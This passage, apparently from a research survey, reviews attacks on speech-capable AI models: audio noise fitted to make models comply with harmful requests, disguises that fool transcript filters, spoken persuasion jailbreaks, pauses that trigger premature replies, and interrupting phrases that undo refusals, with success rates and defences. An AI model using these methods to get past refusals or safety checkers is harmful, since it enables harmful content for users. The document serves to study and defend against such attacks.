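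Among the systems that refuse most often, GPT-4o shows the closest match between an end-to-end model and a cascade. In VoiceBench, GPT-4o-Audio refused 513 of the 520 spoken requests, and the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o refused 511. AHELM, a broader benchmark of audio models, gave similar safety scores of 0.994 for GPT-4o Audio and 0.989 for cascades built on GPT-4o. An end-to-end model can evidently refuse plain spoken requests as reliably as a cascade. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether the model generates text before it speaks, or whether safety training on speech would have produced the same result without that text. Both systems also scored so close to 100 percent that the test could hardly detect a difference between them.

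### The comparison that would settle it

To isolate the effect of internal text, researchers would have to train the same model several times and vary only the internal text it produces. They could start from a text model that refuses reliably and train four versions on the same speech data. The first would produce no internal text, the second only a user transcript, the third only the text of its reply, and the fourth both. Researchers would then give each version the same harmful requests as speech, and give the base model those requests as text.

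A simple way to express the result is the share of lost refusals that the text recovers,

R = (s₁ − s₀) / (w − s₀),

where w is the refusal rate of the base model for written requests, s₀ is the rate for spoken requests without internal text, and s₁ is the rate with it. Suppose the base model refuses 98 percent and the version without text refuses 20 percent. If reply text raises this to 35 percent, it recovers 15 of the 78 lost points, or about 19 percent. If a user transcript raises it to 80 percent, it recovers about 77 percent. (These numbers are invented.) R is meaningful only when speech training has cost the model a good many refusals, so researchers would learn little from starting with a model like GPT-4o-Audio.

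Scoring matters as much as training. Judges should listen to the audio that the user hears and sort answers into refusals, harmful answers and answers that are neither, which would have prevented the confusion over Moshi. The test should also include harmless requests on similar subjects, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfect. With 520 requests and refusal rates near 90 percent, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 3.6 percentage points, so detecting a smaller difference would require more requests.

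Writing a transcript might improve a model's refusals partly because it gives the model extra steps of computation before it answers, whatever the words are. Comparing this model with a version that writes the same number of meaningless filler tokens would show how much of any improvement comes from having the request in writing.

None of the benchmarks above includes such a set of models, but researchers have already trained suitable sets for other purposes. Arora and colleagues built SCoT in these four versions and compared their answer quality and delay. Défossez and colleagues trained Moshi with and without its inner monologue, but its base model had few refusals for the internal text to recover. The SCoT versions would be the better starting point if the text model they share refuses harmful written requests. Playing them the 520 VoiceBench recordings would take far less work than training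 new models.

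## Attacks with altered audio

An attacker can alter the sound of a request without changing its words. A return to text seemed most likely to help against this kind of attack, but it helps only if the model generates safe text from the altered recording and then follows that text.

### When the written reply turns harmful

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaMA-Omni, which produces speech and text at the same time, and Qwen2-Audio, which produces only text. They converted 246 harmful requests from AdvBench to speech in three synthetic voices. They then used full access to each model to search for faint noise that would make the written reply begin by agreeing to the request.

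| Input | Attack success rate, Qwen2-Audio | Attack success rate, LLaMA-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Written request, given to the underlying text model | 0% | 0% |
| Clean speech | 0% | 0% |
| Speech with random noise | 0% | 0% |
| Speech with noise fitted to the model | 79.47% | 91.69% |

Random noise had no effect, so a merely poor recording does not explain the result.

The reply text gave no protection because the attack targeted it. The attacker searched for noise that made particular written words more likely, and this noise influenced the model before it wrote its first word. Djanibekov and colleagues scored the text rather than the speech, but LLaMA-Omni was trained to speak the words it writes, so its speech presumably turned harmful along with the text, unlike in a text–speech split.

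The zeros in the table are weak evidence that a model is safe. In VoiceBench, LLaMA-Omni refused only 11 percent of similar spoken requests. Both results can be true because Djanibekov and colleagues counted stock phrases of agreement, such as "Sure", while VoiceBench counted stock phrases of refusal. A muddled answer with neither kind of phrase therefore counts as safe in the first test and as a failure to refuse in the second. The high figures have a similar weakness, because a model can agree to a request without fulfilling it. When asked for a book promoting illegal drugs, Qwen2-Audio agreed and then summarised *The Great Gatsby*.

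The harmful text at least remains visible to a checker. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) gave requests and replies from their own attacks to Llama-Guard-3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful cases but also flagged 50 to 100 percent of the safe ones, including replies that only repeated the request. These false alarms all came from failed attacks, so they don't show how often the checker would interrupt an innocent user.

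Djanibekov and colleagues noticed that both models sometimes gave the harmful content first and then added a refusal. A simple program that searched the text for refusal phrases would mark these answers as safe, and a user listening to LLaMA-Omni would hear the harmful part before the refusal.

### Undoing the noise

The text models inside these systems can still refuse, so removing the effect of the noise should bring the refusals back. Djanibekov and colleagues tried this by finding the neurons that the noise disturbed most. For a neuron i, they computed

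Dᵢ = (1/L) Σ |Aᵢ(xₙ + eₙ) − Aᵢ(xₙ)|,

where xₙ is the clean input at position n of L, eₙ is the noise, and Aᵢ is the neuron's activation, or output. They then replaced the activations of the most disturbed neurons with the values that the clean recording produced. The table gives their results for Qwen2-Audio.

| Defence | Altered requests that drew no harmful answer | Usefulness on ordinary audio (1–10) |
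|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 |
| Adding a little white noise | 97.6% | 5.96 |
| Removing noise from the recording | 99.2% | 6.28 |
| Replacing 10% of activations in the audio encoder | 99.86% | 6.41 |
| Replacing 20% of activations in the language model | 99.05% | 6.83 |

Replacing activations in the language model kept the answers as useful as before, but Djanibekov and colleagues tested safety and usefulness under different conditions. The safety test used the clean recording, which a real defender would not have, while the usefulness test used a denoised recording as a substitute. The method also requires three times as much computation as an ordinary reply.

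Simple noise removal did almost as well on safety. This supports the idea that the model's ability to refuse was intact and the altered sound was suppressing it. However, the attack recordings had been fitted to the undefended model, and an attacker who knew about the defence could look for noise that survives it. When Chen and colleagues compressed their attack recordings or added noise to them in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, more than 20 percent of the harmful requests still succeeded at least once in ten tries.

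Written instructions can also make a model more likely to refuse. When Feng and colleagues added a defensive system prompt to their ten models, the success rate of waveform edits fell from 22.3 to 2.2 percent, but the models also refused 46.1 percent of harmless requests, up from 17.1 percent. A similar written reminder was much less effective in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, where the noise had been fitted to the model. On Qwen2-Audio, the reminder lowered the success rate only from 83.6 to 54.8 percent. Text in the model's context evidently affects refusals, but noise fitted to the model can outweigh it.

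### What a recogniser hears

Filtering a transcript from a separate recogniser may fail to catch altered audio, because the recogniser can get the sensitive words wrong. Djanibekov and colleagues ran their attack recordings through Whisper, which got between 6.0 and 16.7 percent of the words wrong, depending on the subject. The errors fell disproportionately on the sensitive words. In one request to build a bomb at home, Whisper transcribed "bomb" as "van". Both attacked models use Whisper's audio encoder, so noise fitted to them may cause more errors in Whisper than in an unrelated recogniser.

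Suppose audio were altered so that a spoken question about building a bomb was transcribed as one about building a van. A cascade would answer the transcript and explain how to build a van. In an end-to-end model, the filter would check the transcribed question about a van while the model answered the spoken one about a bomb.

An accurate transcript can also fail to show an attack. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) attacked SALMONN, a model that takes a recording and a written instruction and answers in text. They altered recordings of music, speech and other sounds to steer the model towards abusive language, then paired each recording with harmful written requests that SALMONN normally declined, most of them for hateful or insulting statements.

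When Gupta and colleagues did not limit the changes to the audio, the transcript often revealed the attack. Whisper transcribed one altered music clip as a first-person declaration of bigotry, and attacks succeeded more often when the transcripts were especially unpleasant. When they kept the changes inconspicuous, Whisper's transcripts stayed correct, yet between 7 and 40 percent of the harmful requests still succeeded. The bottom of that range means little, since random noise not fitted to the model reached 8 percent. They concluded that filtering transcripts does not reliably detect such audio.

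Their experiment also comes close to testing whether a correct user transcript restores refusals. SALMONN received the harmful request as error-free text and refused it without the altered audio, but sometimes complied when that audio was added, as the chain-of-modality formula allows. The model's accuracy on easy reasoning questions stayed close to 100 percent with the altered audio, so confusion alone does not explain its compliance. However, the text came from the user rather than from the model's own transcription, and the recording was not a spoken version of the same request. A model that transcribes speech itself might weigh text and audio differently.

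In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen and colleagues tested a transcript filter by transcribing their attack recordings with Whisper and having OpenAI's moderation tool score the transcripts from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Undisguised recordings of harmful requests scored above 0.7. Scores dropped close to zero when the researchers sped up the speech or used harmless speech, sound effects or music instead. These disguises did not weaken the attacks much. On Qwen2-Audio, disguised recordings succeeded in 67.5 to 94.4 percent of tries, compared with 83.6 percent for undisguised ones.

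If a recording contains only music or a harmless question, even an accurate transcript can be useless to a filter because the harmful request is not in the words. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that start from a spoken question about the weather. As the researchers adjusted the sound, the model's answers changed from refusals to detailed harmful instructions unrelated to the weather.

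Even if checking the transcript fails to catch an attack, the transcript could still block it if designers deleted the recording after transcription, so that the model had only the text to work from. If altered audio were transcribed as a question about the weather, for example, the model would reply about the weather, whatever else was in the sound.

Chen and colleagues also studied an attacker who plays a sound after someone else has finished speaking. The aim was to make the assistant answer an ordinary question with a fixed, rude refusal, and this worked almost every time on the open models. It worked on GPT-4o-Audio in 13 to 34 percent of cases, counting a case as a success if any of ten tries worked, but every attempt to obtain harmful content from that model failed. Llama-Guard-3 flagged none of the rude replies, presumably because a refusal containing one swear word doesn't look unsafe.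 A checker that reads the reply text can therefore miss an attack even when that text contains the attacker's chosen words.

### An attack on a model that transcribes

SpeechGPT is the most relevant model here because it is designed to write a transcript of the user's speech before it replies. In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) used full access to SpeechGPT to search for audio tokens that would make it agree to forbidden requests. Their attack succeeded 89 percent of the time on average across six kinds of request. An earlier attack that presented the request as part of a spoken story succeeded 75 percent of the time.

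These rates show that SpeechGPT's design did not stop such an attacker, but they don't show what internal text the model wrote. SpeechGPT's refusals were also already fairly weak, so the result is limited evidence against transcripts in a model that refuses reliably. The attacker's knowledge of the model seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues attacked SpeechGPT with recordings fitted to other models, at most 5.0 percent of attempts succeeded.

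### Restoring the weaknesses along with the refusals

Text can also bring back a text model's vulnerabilities. *The Alignment Curse*, by Chen and colleagues, predicts that closer alignment between speech and text carries written jailbreaks over into speech, and tests this on five models with 100 harmful requests. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how specifically and convincingly an answer helps with the harmful request.

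| How the attacker worded the request | Average harm score, written | Average harm score, read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| With techniques of persuasion | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| With strategies that another model discovered | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Inside nested scenarios, such as unfinished code | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The best attacks designed specifically for audio averaged 0.62, so reading a persuasive text aloud was more effective. The nested scenarios probably lost the most because they depend on punctuation and line breaks, which a voice can't reproduce reliably.

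Chen and colleagues also estimated δ, the divergence between the internal states for speech and text. For persuasive requests to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, δ was 0.02, so their bound √(δ/2) allows a difference of at most 0.10 between the scores for the written and spoken versions. The scores were 0.84 in writing and 0.75 in speech, a difference of 0.09. For the strategies that another model discovered, δ was 0.22, so the bound was 0.33, and the measured difference was 0.25.

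The close fit is encouraging for the theory but doesn't prove it. To make the estimate manageable, Chen and colleagues reduced each hidden state to 15 dimensions. The reduction can hide differences between speech and text but cannot create them, so the true divergence may be larger than estimated and the bound looser than it appears.

InteractiveOmni's estimated divergence was above 3 for all three kinds of jailbreak, too high for the bound to guarantee anything. Persuasive requests had a harm score of 0.83 in writing but only 0.35 when read aloud. If the model wrote an accurate transcript of the user's speech and relied on it, the score for spoken persuasive requests could rise towards 0.83. The model already handled plain spoken requests fairly well, with a harm score of 0.09, so a transcript could make it less safe overall.

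In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, written jailbreaks succeeded 42.7 percent of the time as text but only 9.1 percent of the time when spoken to older end-to-end models. Many of the spoken versions failed simply because some audio encoders accept at most 30 seconds and the recordings were longer. This protection disappears once a model can handle longer speech.

The bound also applies to refusals, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for altered audio, which may make the internal states for speech and text differ more. Replacing the recording with an accurate transcript would remove that difference, but it would also give the text model a persuasive jailbreak as text, the form in which it works best. The overall effect on safety therefore depends on whether altered audio or persuasive jailbreaks are more common.

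### A wrong transcript or an ignored one

Altered audio may cause a model to transcribe the user's speech incorrectly, or to transcribe it correctly but give a reply that doesn't follow the transcript. Better speech recognition would help only with the first problem. Addressing the second would mean removing the recording from the context or training the model to follow the text.

Gupta and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can ignore correct text, because SALMONN received the harmful request as text and Whisper transcribed the inconspicuous recordings correctly. *SPIRIT* shows that noise can cause errors in Whisper's transcripts, but the attacked models did not produce transcripts of their own, so those errors can't explain why the models complied. The moderation scores in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* don't distinguish ignored correct text from faulty transcripts, because a low score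 could come from an accurate transcript of harmless speech or from a failed transcript of speech that was too fast.

Researchers could use SpeechGPT to test directly whether an attack succeeds because the transcript is wrong. They could save the transcript the model writes during a successful attack that uses a harmful spoken request. If the transcript is correct, the model complied despite having the right words. If it is wrong, they could replace it with the correct words, leave the recording in place and let the model continue. If the model then refused, the wrong transcript would have caused the failure, but if it still complied, the sound could override even correct text.

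Moshi and most other full-duplex models don't write a transcript of the user's speech, so researchers would first have to add one. Researchers have already studied attacks on full-duplex models without adding a transcript. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) describes tests with 520 harmful requests, and attacks that dictate the model's response or keep it silent for ten seconds.

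## Experiments on timing and interruption

Besides adding adversarial noise to a request, a user in a full-duplex conversation can control when each word arrives, which takes no technical skill. A cascade usually waits for the whole transcript before its text model writes anything. A full-duplex model commits to its text step by step, so it might begin to help before the harmful part of a request arrives, or begin to refuse and then drop the refusal when the user interrupts.

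### Starting before the request is complete

People often pause in the middle of a sentence, and full-duplex models often treat the pause as the end of a turn. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) played recordings of such pauses to Moshi and PersonaPlex. Moshi started a full reply during 44.5 percent of the synthetic recordings and 52.8 percent of the natural ones, and PersonaPlex did so during 48.2 and 44.4 percent. A cascade that Zhang and colleagues tested for MTR-DuplexBench stayed silent through every pause, but then took more than nine seconds to answer.

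An early start matters for safety when the words after the pause make the request harmful. *When Intent Arrives Late* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LateIntent-Bench to measure this. Each of its 98 items pairs one ambiguous opening with two endings, one harmless and one harmful. The earlier email example fits this pattern, since "How do I get into an email account that" could end with "I've locked myself out of" or "isn't mine".

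The researchers synthesised every request as a single utterance in the same voice. They then inserted 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds of silence just before the ending, so that only the timing changed. With two endings and four pause lengths, this gave 784 sessions per model, or 3,136 across the four models. After each request, the user's side stayed silent for 15 seconds to give the model time to answer.

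The premature response rate is

P(t_onset < t_reveal),

where t_onset is the moment the model starts speaking in response and t_reveal is the moment the ending begins. Harmful engagement is the share of harmful requests that the model accepts and starts to help with, and benign engagement is the same share for harmless requests. A model doesn't have to complete the task to count as engaging, because the models completed too few tasks in pilot runs for a useful comparison.

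| Model | Pause | Premature responses | Harmful engagement | Benign engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0 s | 0.0% | 60.2% | 99.0% |
| PersonaPlex | 0.5 s | 33.2% | 59.2% | 96.9% |
| PersonaPlex | 1 s | 58.2% | 64.3% | 95.9% |
| PersonaPlex | 1.5 s | 64.3% | 73.5% | 100.0% |
| Moshi | 0 s | 4.1% | 31.6% | 61.2% |
| Moshi | 0.5 s | 25.0% | 31.6% | 65.3% |
| Moshi | 1 s | 31.1% | 37.8% | 60.2% |
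| Moshi | 1.5 s | 35.7% | 42.9% | 59.2% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 0 s | 0.0% | 3.1% | 76.5% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 0.5 s | 0.0% | 3.1% | 79.6% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 1 s | 40.8% | 8.2% | 76.5% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 1.5 s | 41.8% | 12.2% | 80.6% |
| FLM-Audio | 0 s | 0.0% | 45.9% | 72.4% |
| FLM-Audio | 0.5 s | 0.0% | 45.9% | 78.6% |
| FLM-Audio | 1 s | 10.2% | 28.6% | 39.8% |
| FLM-Audio | 1.5 s | 96.4% | 18.4% | 37.8% |

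Some of the rise in premature responses follows from the definition, since a longer pause leaves more time for a reply to count as premature. The changes in engagement are more informative. With the longest pause, PersonaPlex started to help with 72 of the 98 harmful requests instead of 59, Moshi with 42 instead of 31, and VoiceChat-11B with 12 instead of 3. Benign engagement hardly changed in these three models, so they became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The difference between Moshi's benign and harmful engagement fell from 29.6 to 16.3 points. With 98 requests, a rise as small as Moshi's could be chance, but similar rises in the other two models make it more convincing.

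Speaking before the user finishes doesn't usually determine whether the model engages with a harmful request. PersonaPlex spoke too soon in 64.3 percent of sessions with the longest pause, but its harmful engagement rose by only 13.3 points. With a half-second pause, it spoke too soon in a third of sessions, and its harmful engagement didn't rise. So in most cases the model either recovered when it heard the rest of the request or would have helped anyway.

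FLM-Audio's harmful engagement fell from 45.9 to 18.4 percent, but its benign engagement also fell by about half, so the model helped less overall. Most of that fall already occurred with a one-second pause, when only 10.2 percent of its responses were premature. This may be because FLM-Audio waits slightly more than a second before it speaks. With a one-second pause, it would start just after the user resumed, so its reply would not count as premature even though it responded only to the opening. The share of premature responses jumped to 96.4 percent with a slightly longer pause, which fits this explanation.

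A language model judged engagement from the speech models' own text streams, so the results describe internal text directly. In their reply text, three of the four models became more willing to help with harmful requests. The scores don't measure whether the speech matched that text.

### The same pause in a different place

A long silence might confuse a model wherever it falls in a request. To test this, Xiao and colleagues moved the 1.5-second pause in 25 of the harmful requests to a point after the harmful aim was clear but before the sentence ended.

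| Model | Harmful engagement, no pause | Pause before the harmful part | Pause after the harm is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 52% | 80% | 60% |
| Moshi | 36% | 48% | 44% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| FLM-Audio | 52% | 20% | 52% |

When the pause came later, premature responses returned to between 0 and 4 percent, the same level as without a pause. Harmful engagement returned fully to its original level in FLM-Audio and most of the way in PersonaPlex and VoiceChat-11B. In Moshi, harmful engagement differed by only one request between the two pause positions, so silence alone could explain most of the increase.

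These results support the idea that the order in which information arrives affects refusals. Xiao and colleagues didn't test a cascade, which could also mistake a long pause for the end of a turn and answer only the opening of the request. Once the rest arrived, though, the cascade's text model would have the whole request in writing and could still refuse, whereas Moshi and PersonaPlex have no written request to return to.

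### Interrupting the reply

A user can also interrupt after making a complete harmful request. OpenAI had noticed that interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour, but gave no figures. In *Duplex Jail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with an attack they call DuplexJail. They used 720 harmful requests, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another standard collection. After each request, they played the same short recorded phrase through the user's audio channel, without tailoring its sound to any model.

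The experiments covered PersonaPlex, FLM-Audio, BayLing-Duplex and PersonaPlex-RL, a version of PersonaPlex that Kyutai trained further to improve its conversational timing. Whisper transcribed each spoken reply, and a classifier judged whether the whole transcript was harmful, so the scores reflect what a user would have heard. The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench for the most effective of three phrases.

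| When the phrase played | PersonaPlex | PersonaPlex-RL | FLM-Audio | BayLing-Duplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 9.4% | 19.3% | 41.2% |
| As the request ended | 29.3% | 39.9% | 15.1% | 34.2% |
| One second after the request | 40.3% | 48.7% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| When a refusal phrase appeared in the model's text | 35.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | not tested |
| After the reply ended | 31.2% | 37.9% | 20.2% | 40.3% |

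PersonaPlex's rate rose from 6.5 to 40.3 percent even though both PersonaPlex models had a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. This increase probably overstates the attack's usual strength, because Roh and colleagues had chosen the phrase by testing candidates on PersonaPlex with the same AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, which they did not use to choose the phrase, the best fixed delay raised PersonaPlex's rate from 11.0 to 25.7 percent and PersonaPlex-RL's from 14.7 to 27.0 percent.

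(The low rates without an interruption don't contradict PersonaPlex's 60.2 percent harmful engagement in LateIntent-Bench. That benchmark used different requests and counted any attempt to start helping, while DuplexJail counted only replies with harmful content.)

Much of the effect doesn't depend on interrupting. PersonaPlex's rate on AdvBench reached 31.2 percent when the phrase came as an ordinary follow-up after the reply, and interrupting one second after the request added only 9.1 points. On HarmBench, the follow-up brought the rate to 23.7 percent, between the 25.7 and 20.5 percent measured for the two fixed delays. An attacker could use the same follow-up on turn-based voice systems, although Roh and colleagues tested only full-duplex models.

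This phrase had little effect on FLM-Audio, but a different one raised the model's rate from 19.3 to 29.6 percent on AdvBench and from 6.5 to 20.2 percent on HarmBench. The second phrase worked best half a second after the request, when FLM-Audio had usually not started to speak, so it was more an addition to the request than an interruption.

BayLing-Duplex gave fewer harmful answers when the phrase came early. When it came one second after the request, the rate of harmful answers fell from 41.2 to 15.3 percent on AdvBench and from 31.3 to 8.8 percent on HarmBench. Roh and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the model became safer, because the interruption may have silenced it or cut its answer short. The AdvBench results fit that explanation. When the phrase came after the reply, too late to interrupt it, the rate was 40.3 percent, almost the same as without an attack.

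### Reading the text stream gave no clear advantage

In one version of the attack, Roh and colleagues watched the model's internal text for phrases such as "I cannot" and played the recording in the next 80-millisecond step. The internal text therefore helped the attacker, who could use it to detect when a refusal had begun.

But an attacker doesn't need that information, because a fixed delay works about as well. On AdvBench, the text-triggered attack succeeded against PersonaPlex 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for a fixed one-second delay. Against PersonaPlex-RL, the rates were 48.6 and 48.7 percent. On HarmBench, the text trigger did slightly better than the best fixed delay against PersonaPlex-RL and slightly worse against PersonaPlex.

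This may be because PersonaPlex starts replying quickly. Judging from recordings without an attack, the one-second mark fell within its reply in every trial, so a timer alone was enough to catch the reply near its start. The text trigger also had fewer chances to work, because a refusal phrase appeared in only about 84 percent of AdvBench trials. Hiding the text stream from users would therefore do little to prevent this attack.

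### Interruptions that don't push for an answer

In MTR-DuplexBench, interruptions made almost no difference to refusal rates. Moshi's refusal rate over ten rounds was 90.7 percent with an interruption in every round and 91.0 percent without any. For Freeze-Omni, the figures were 99.5 and 99.7 percent.

Zhang and colleagues used a different kind of interruption. They cut off the model's reply between a quarter and half of the way through and played the next harmful request, which was unrelated to the previous one and did not press the model to reconsider a refusal. Moshi's rates probably also include many confused replies. In a separate test with harmless conversation, Moshi stopped for the interruption and then replied in only 54.2 percent of rounds.

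*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real conversation by having GPT-Realtime, an OpenAI voice model, play the user. In the safety scenarios, GPT-Realtime pursued a risky request over several turns. A fast version could interrupt the other model, while a slow version waited for it to finish or pause for a long time. A language model scored safety from 1 to 5.

| Model | Fast, may interrupt | Slow, waits |
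|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 4.44 | 4.53 |
| Freeze-Omni | 3.94 | 4.27 |
| Moshi | 3.67 | 3.51 |

Freeze-Omni did somewhat worse at the fast pace, and Moshi did slightly better. Together with the results from MTR-DuplexBench, this suggests that being interrupted isn't enough to undo a refusal. The large effects in DuplexJail came from phrases selected because they led PersonaPlex to give harmful answers.

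Developers of commercial full-duplex models have published less about this. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* acknowledges that real-time conversation poses different safety problems from turn-taking, and describes training the model to keep refusing over several turns. But its reported refusal rate of 99.0 percent on HarmBench is for written requests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live gives no separate results for interruptions either.

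### Training for smoother conversation

Developers want full-duplex models to respond well to interruptions, but this can conflict with maintaining a refusal. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) describes a common test in which the model should stop talking and address what the user has just said. A model that continues its earlier reply does poorly, even though continuing would be safer if that reply were a refusal.

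Ohashi and colleagues trained Moshi and PersonaPlex to handle pauses, turn-taking and interruptions better, and to make short listening sounds like "mm-hm". In each training step, the model produced several continuations of a recorded conversation. A program scored their timing, a language model scored whether the longer replies made sense, and training made the higher-scoring continuations more likely. The training objective used only the probabilities of the text tokens, because the text stream controls both what the model says and when it speaks. The timing rewards therefore affected the same text tokens that the model uses to refuse a request, and none of the rewards concerned safety.

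The researchers trained separate versions of the model on two collections of conversations. Fisher contains telephone calls between strangers, and Seamless Interaction contains improvised scenes by actors and natural conversations. The safety scores come from Full-Duplex-Bench-v2 with the fast version of GPT-Realtime.

| Model | Extra training | Replies during synthetic pauses | Safety score (1–5) |
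|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | None | 44.5% | 2.72 |
| Moshi | Fisher | 22.6% | 2.82 |
| Moshi | Seamless | 30.7% | 3.44 |
| PersonaPlex | None | 48.2% | 3.26 |
| PersonaPlex | Fisher | 32.8% | 3.00 |
| PersonaPlex | Seamless | 35.0% | 3.28 |

Training on Fisher made PersonaPlex less safe by this measure. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that the friendly, cooperative style of the calls made the model less cautious. In their example dialogue, the original PersonaPlex also fails to refuse, but the retrained version gives short, encouraging replies such as "Yeah". Kyutai released the Seamless versions and warns in the *moshika-rl-seamless* model card that the conversational style of training data can affect safety.

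The evidence for this loss is fairly weak. PersonaPlex's score fell by 0.26 points, while the two research groups' scores for the original Moshi differ by 0.95 points on the same benchmark at the same fast pace. Ohashi and colleagues had changed how the two models exchanged audio and gave silent sessions the lowest score, so details of the set-up evidently affect scores a lot. In addition, Moshi's score rose with both kinds of training.

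DuplexJail provides a second measurement, using the Seamless version of PersonaPlex, whose benchmark score had not fallen. Without an interruption, this version gave harmful answers to 9.4 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 6.5 percent for the original. When the interrupting phrase came one second after the request, the figures were 48.7 and 40.3 percent. Training for interactivity may therefore make a model less safe in a way that Full-Duplex-Bench-v2 doesn't detect.

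The same training could also help, because both retrained models waited through more of the users' pauses, which should reduce the premature replies that LateIntent-Bench measures. Running that benchmark on the retrained models would show whether this waiting leads to more refusals when the harmful part of a request comes late.

### How well a written refusal holds

Roh and colleagues scored each response as a whole and didn't count how often a refusal turned into compliance. A transcript with harmful content might begin with a refusal or contain none. Their text-triggered attack still allows a rough estimate of the rate, because the phrase played only after the model had written something that looked like a refusal.

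In the remaining trials nothing played, so those trials should turn out as they would without an attack. The whole increase in harmful answers must then come from the trials in which a refusal phrase appeared. If f is the share of such trials, s₀ the attack success rate without an attack and s₁ the rate with the text-triggered attack, the phrase raised the chance of a harmful answer in those trials by

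Δ = (s₁ − s₀) / f.

For PersonaPlex on AdvBench, this is (35.6 − 6.5) / 0.84, or about 35 percentage points. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

| Model | Increase after a written refusal phrase, AdvBench | Increase after a written refusal phrase, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 35 points | 19 points |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 47 points | 26 points |
| FLM-Audio | −1 point | 3 points |

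After PersonaPlex had begun a refusal in its text, a single spoken phrase led to a harmful answer in roughly a third of the AdvBench cases and a fifth of the HarmBench cases. The same phrase hardly weakened FLM-Audio's refusals. FLM-Audio writes whole sentences ahead of its speech, which might make its refusals harder to interrupt, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to this.

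The estimate may understate how durable written refusals are, because a phrase such as "I'm sorry" can begin a sentence that isn't a refusal. It also doesn't measure how much of the refusal the user heard before the answer changed.

A developer could monitor the text stream for refusal phrases, as the attacker does, and have the system ignore the user's audio until the model has finished declining. That would block the interruption but not the follow-up, which still brought PersonaPlex's rate to 31.2 percent on AdvBench. Only about 16 percent of PersonaPlex's replies lacked a refusal phrase, so the model must have helped in some cases even with its own refusal in context, as both text and speech.

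## Whether the written and spoken replies agree

LateIntent-Bench scored only the text that models wrote, and DuplexJail scored only transcripts of what they said aloud. Neither could detect when the two disagreed, such as when a model refused a request in writing but helped with it aloud. Any safety check that reads a model's text has the same limitation, so its value depends on how reliably the speech follows the text.

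### How the two can come apart

In an end-to-end model, the reply text influences the spoken reply but does not fully determine it. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible audio token, based on the text, the user's recording and the speech generated so far. The program then normally draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Tokens that match the written word are usually by far the most likely, but others remain possible.

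The longer a reply is, the more likely the speech is to depart from the text. Suppose a model says each word as written 99.9 percent of the time (an invented figure), independently of the other words. It then says n words without a mistake with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is 99.3 percent for "Sorry, I can't help you with that" and 82 percent for a 200-word answer. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because every audio token goes back into the context. For example, a model that has skipped a line may carry on from the wrong place.

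Models learn to match text and speech from examples, and some of those examples contain mismatches. Moshi's training text came mostly from the Whisper recogniser, which makes mistakes. During pre-training, Défossez and colleagues also hid the accompanying text with a probability of 30 percent, so Moshi learned to produce speech both with and without text.

A small change in training can make a model's written and spoken replies disagree often. In one variant of their repair for Step-Audio-2-mini's internal text, Tan and colleagues compared the model with its text-only mode across the whole vocabulary, including audio tokens, rather than only on text tokens. The resulting model's text was right for 60.7 percent of the spoken mathematics questions, but its transcribed speech was right for only 11.2 percent, so on at least 49.5 percent of the questions the text was right and the speech was not.

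Much of that speech was presumably garbled or missing, rather than clearly stating a different answer. Even so, a developer who read only the text would have chosen this version, because its written answers were slightly better than those of the version that spoke best. Training that adjusts only the probabilities of text tokens, as in the work of Ohashi and colleagues, might likewise teach a model to refuse more reliably in text than in speech.

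### What the speech-producing part receives

The risk of a split also depends on what information reaches the part of the system that makes the sound. A synthesiser that receives only the reply text r produces audio a with probability p(a | r). A talker that also receives the thinker's hidden states h produces it with probability p(a | r, h). The hidden states depend on the user's recording u as well as on the text. For the text-only synthesiser,

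I(a; u | r) = 0,

which means that once the text is known, the sound carries no further information about the recording. For the talker, this quantity can be greater than zero.

If the model answers the earlier request for help with reading a neighbour's email by writing "Sorry, I can't help you with that," a text-only synthesiser receives the same seven words as it would if the user had asked about explosives. It could mispronounce or drop a word, but it has no information from which to produce instructions about email. A talker that receives hidden states might have such information, although it is unclear how much of a harmful answer those states contain when the thinker refuses. The talker has also learned to voice replies rather than compose them, so it may be unable to produce a coherent answer of its own.

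This second safeguard is weaker in SpeechGPT and Moshi. In both, the large network that composes the reply also shapes the sound, so the knowledge needed for a harmful answer is available when the speech is generated.

### Measuring agreement

To measure agreement, researchers transcribe the spoken reply with a recogniser and compare the transcript with the reply text. The word error rate is

(S + D + I) / N,

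where S is the number of words replaced by others, D the number dropped, I the number added, and N the number of words in the reply text.

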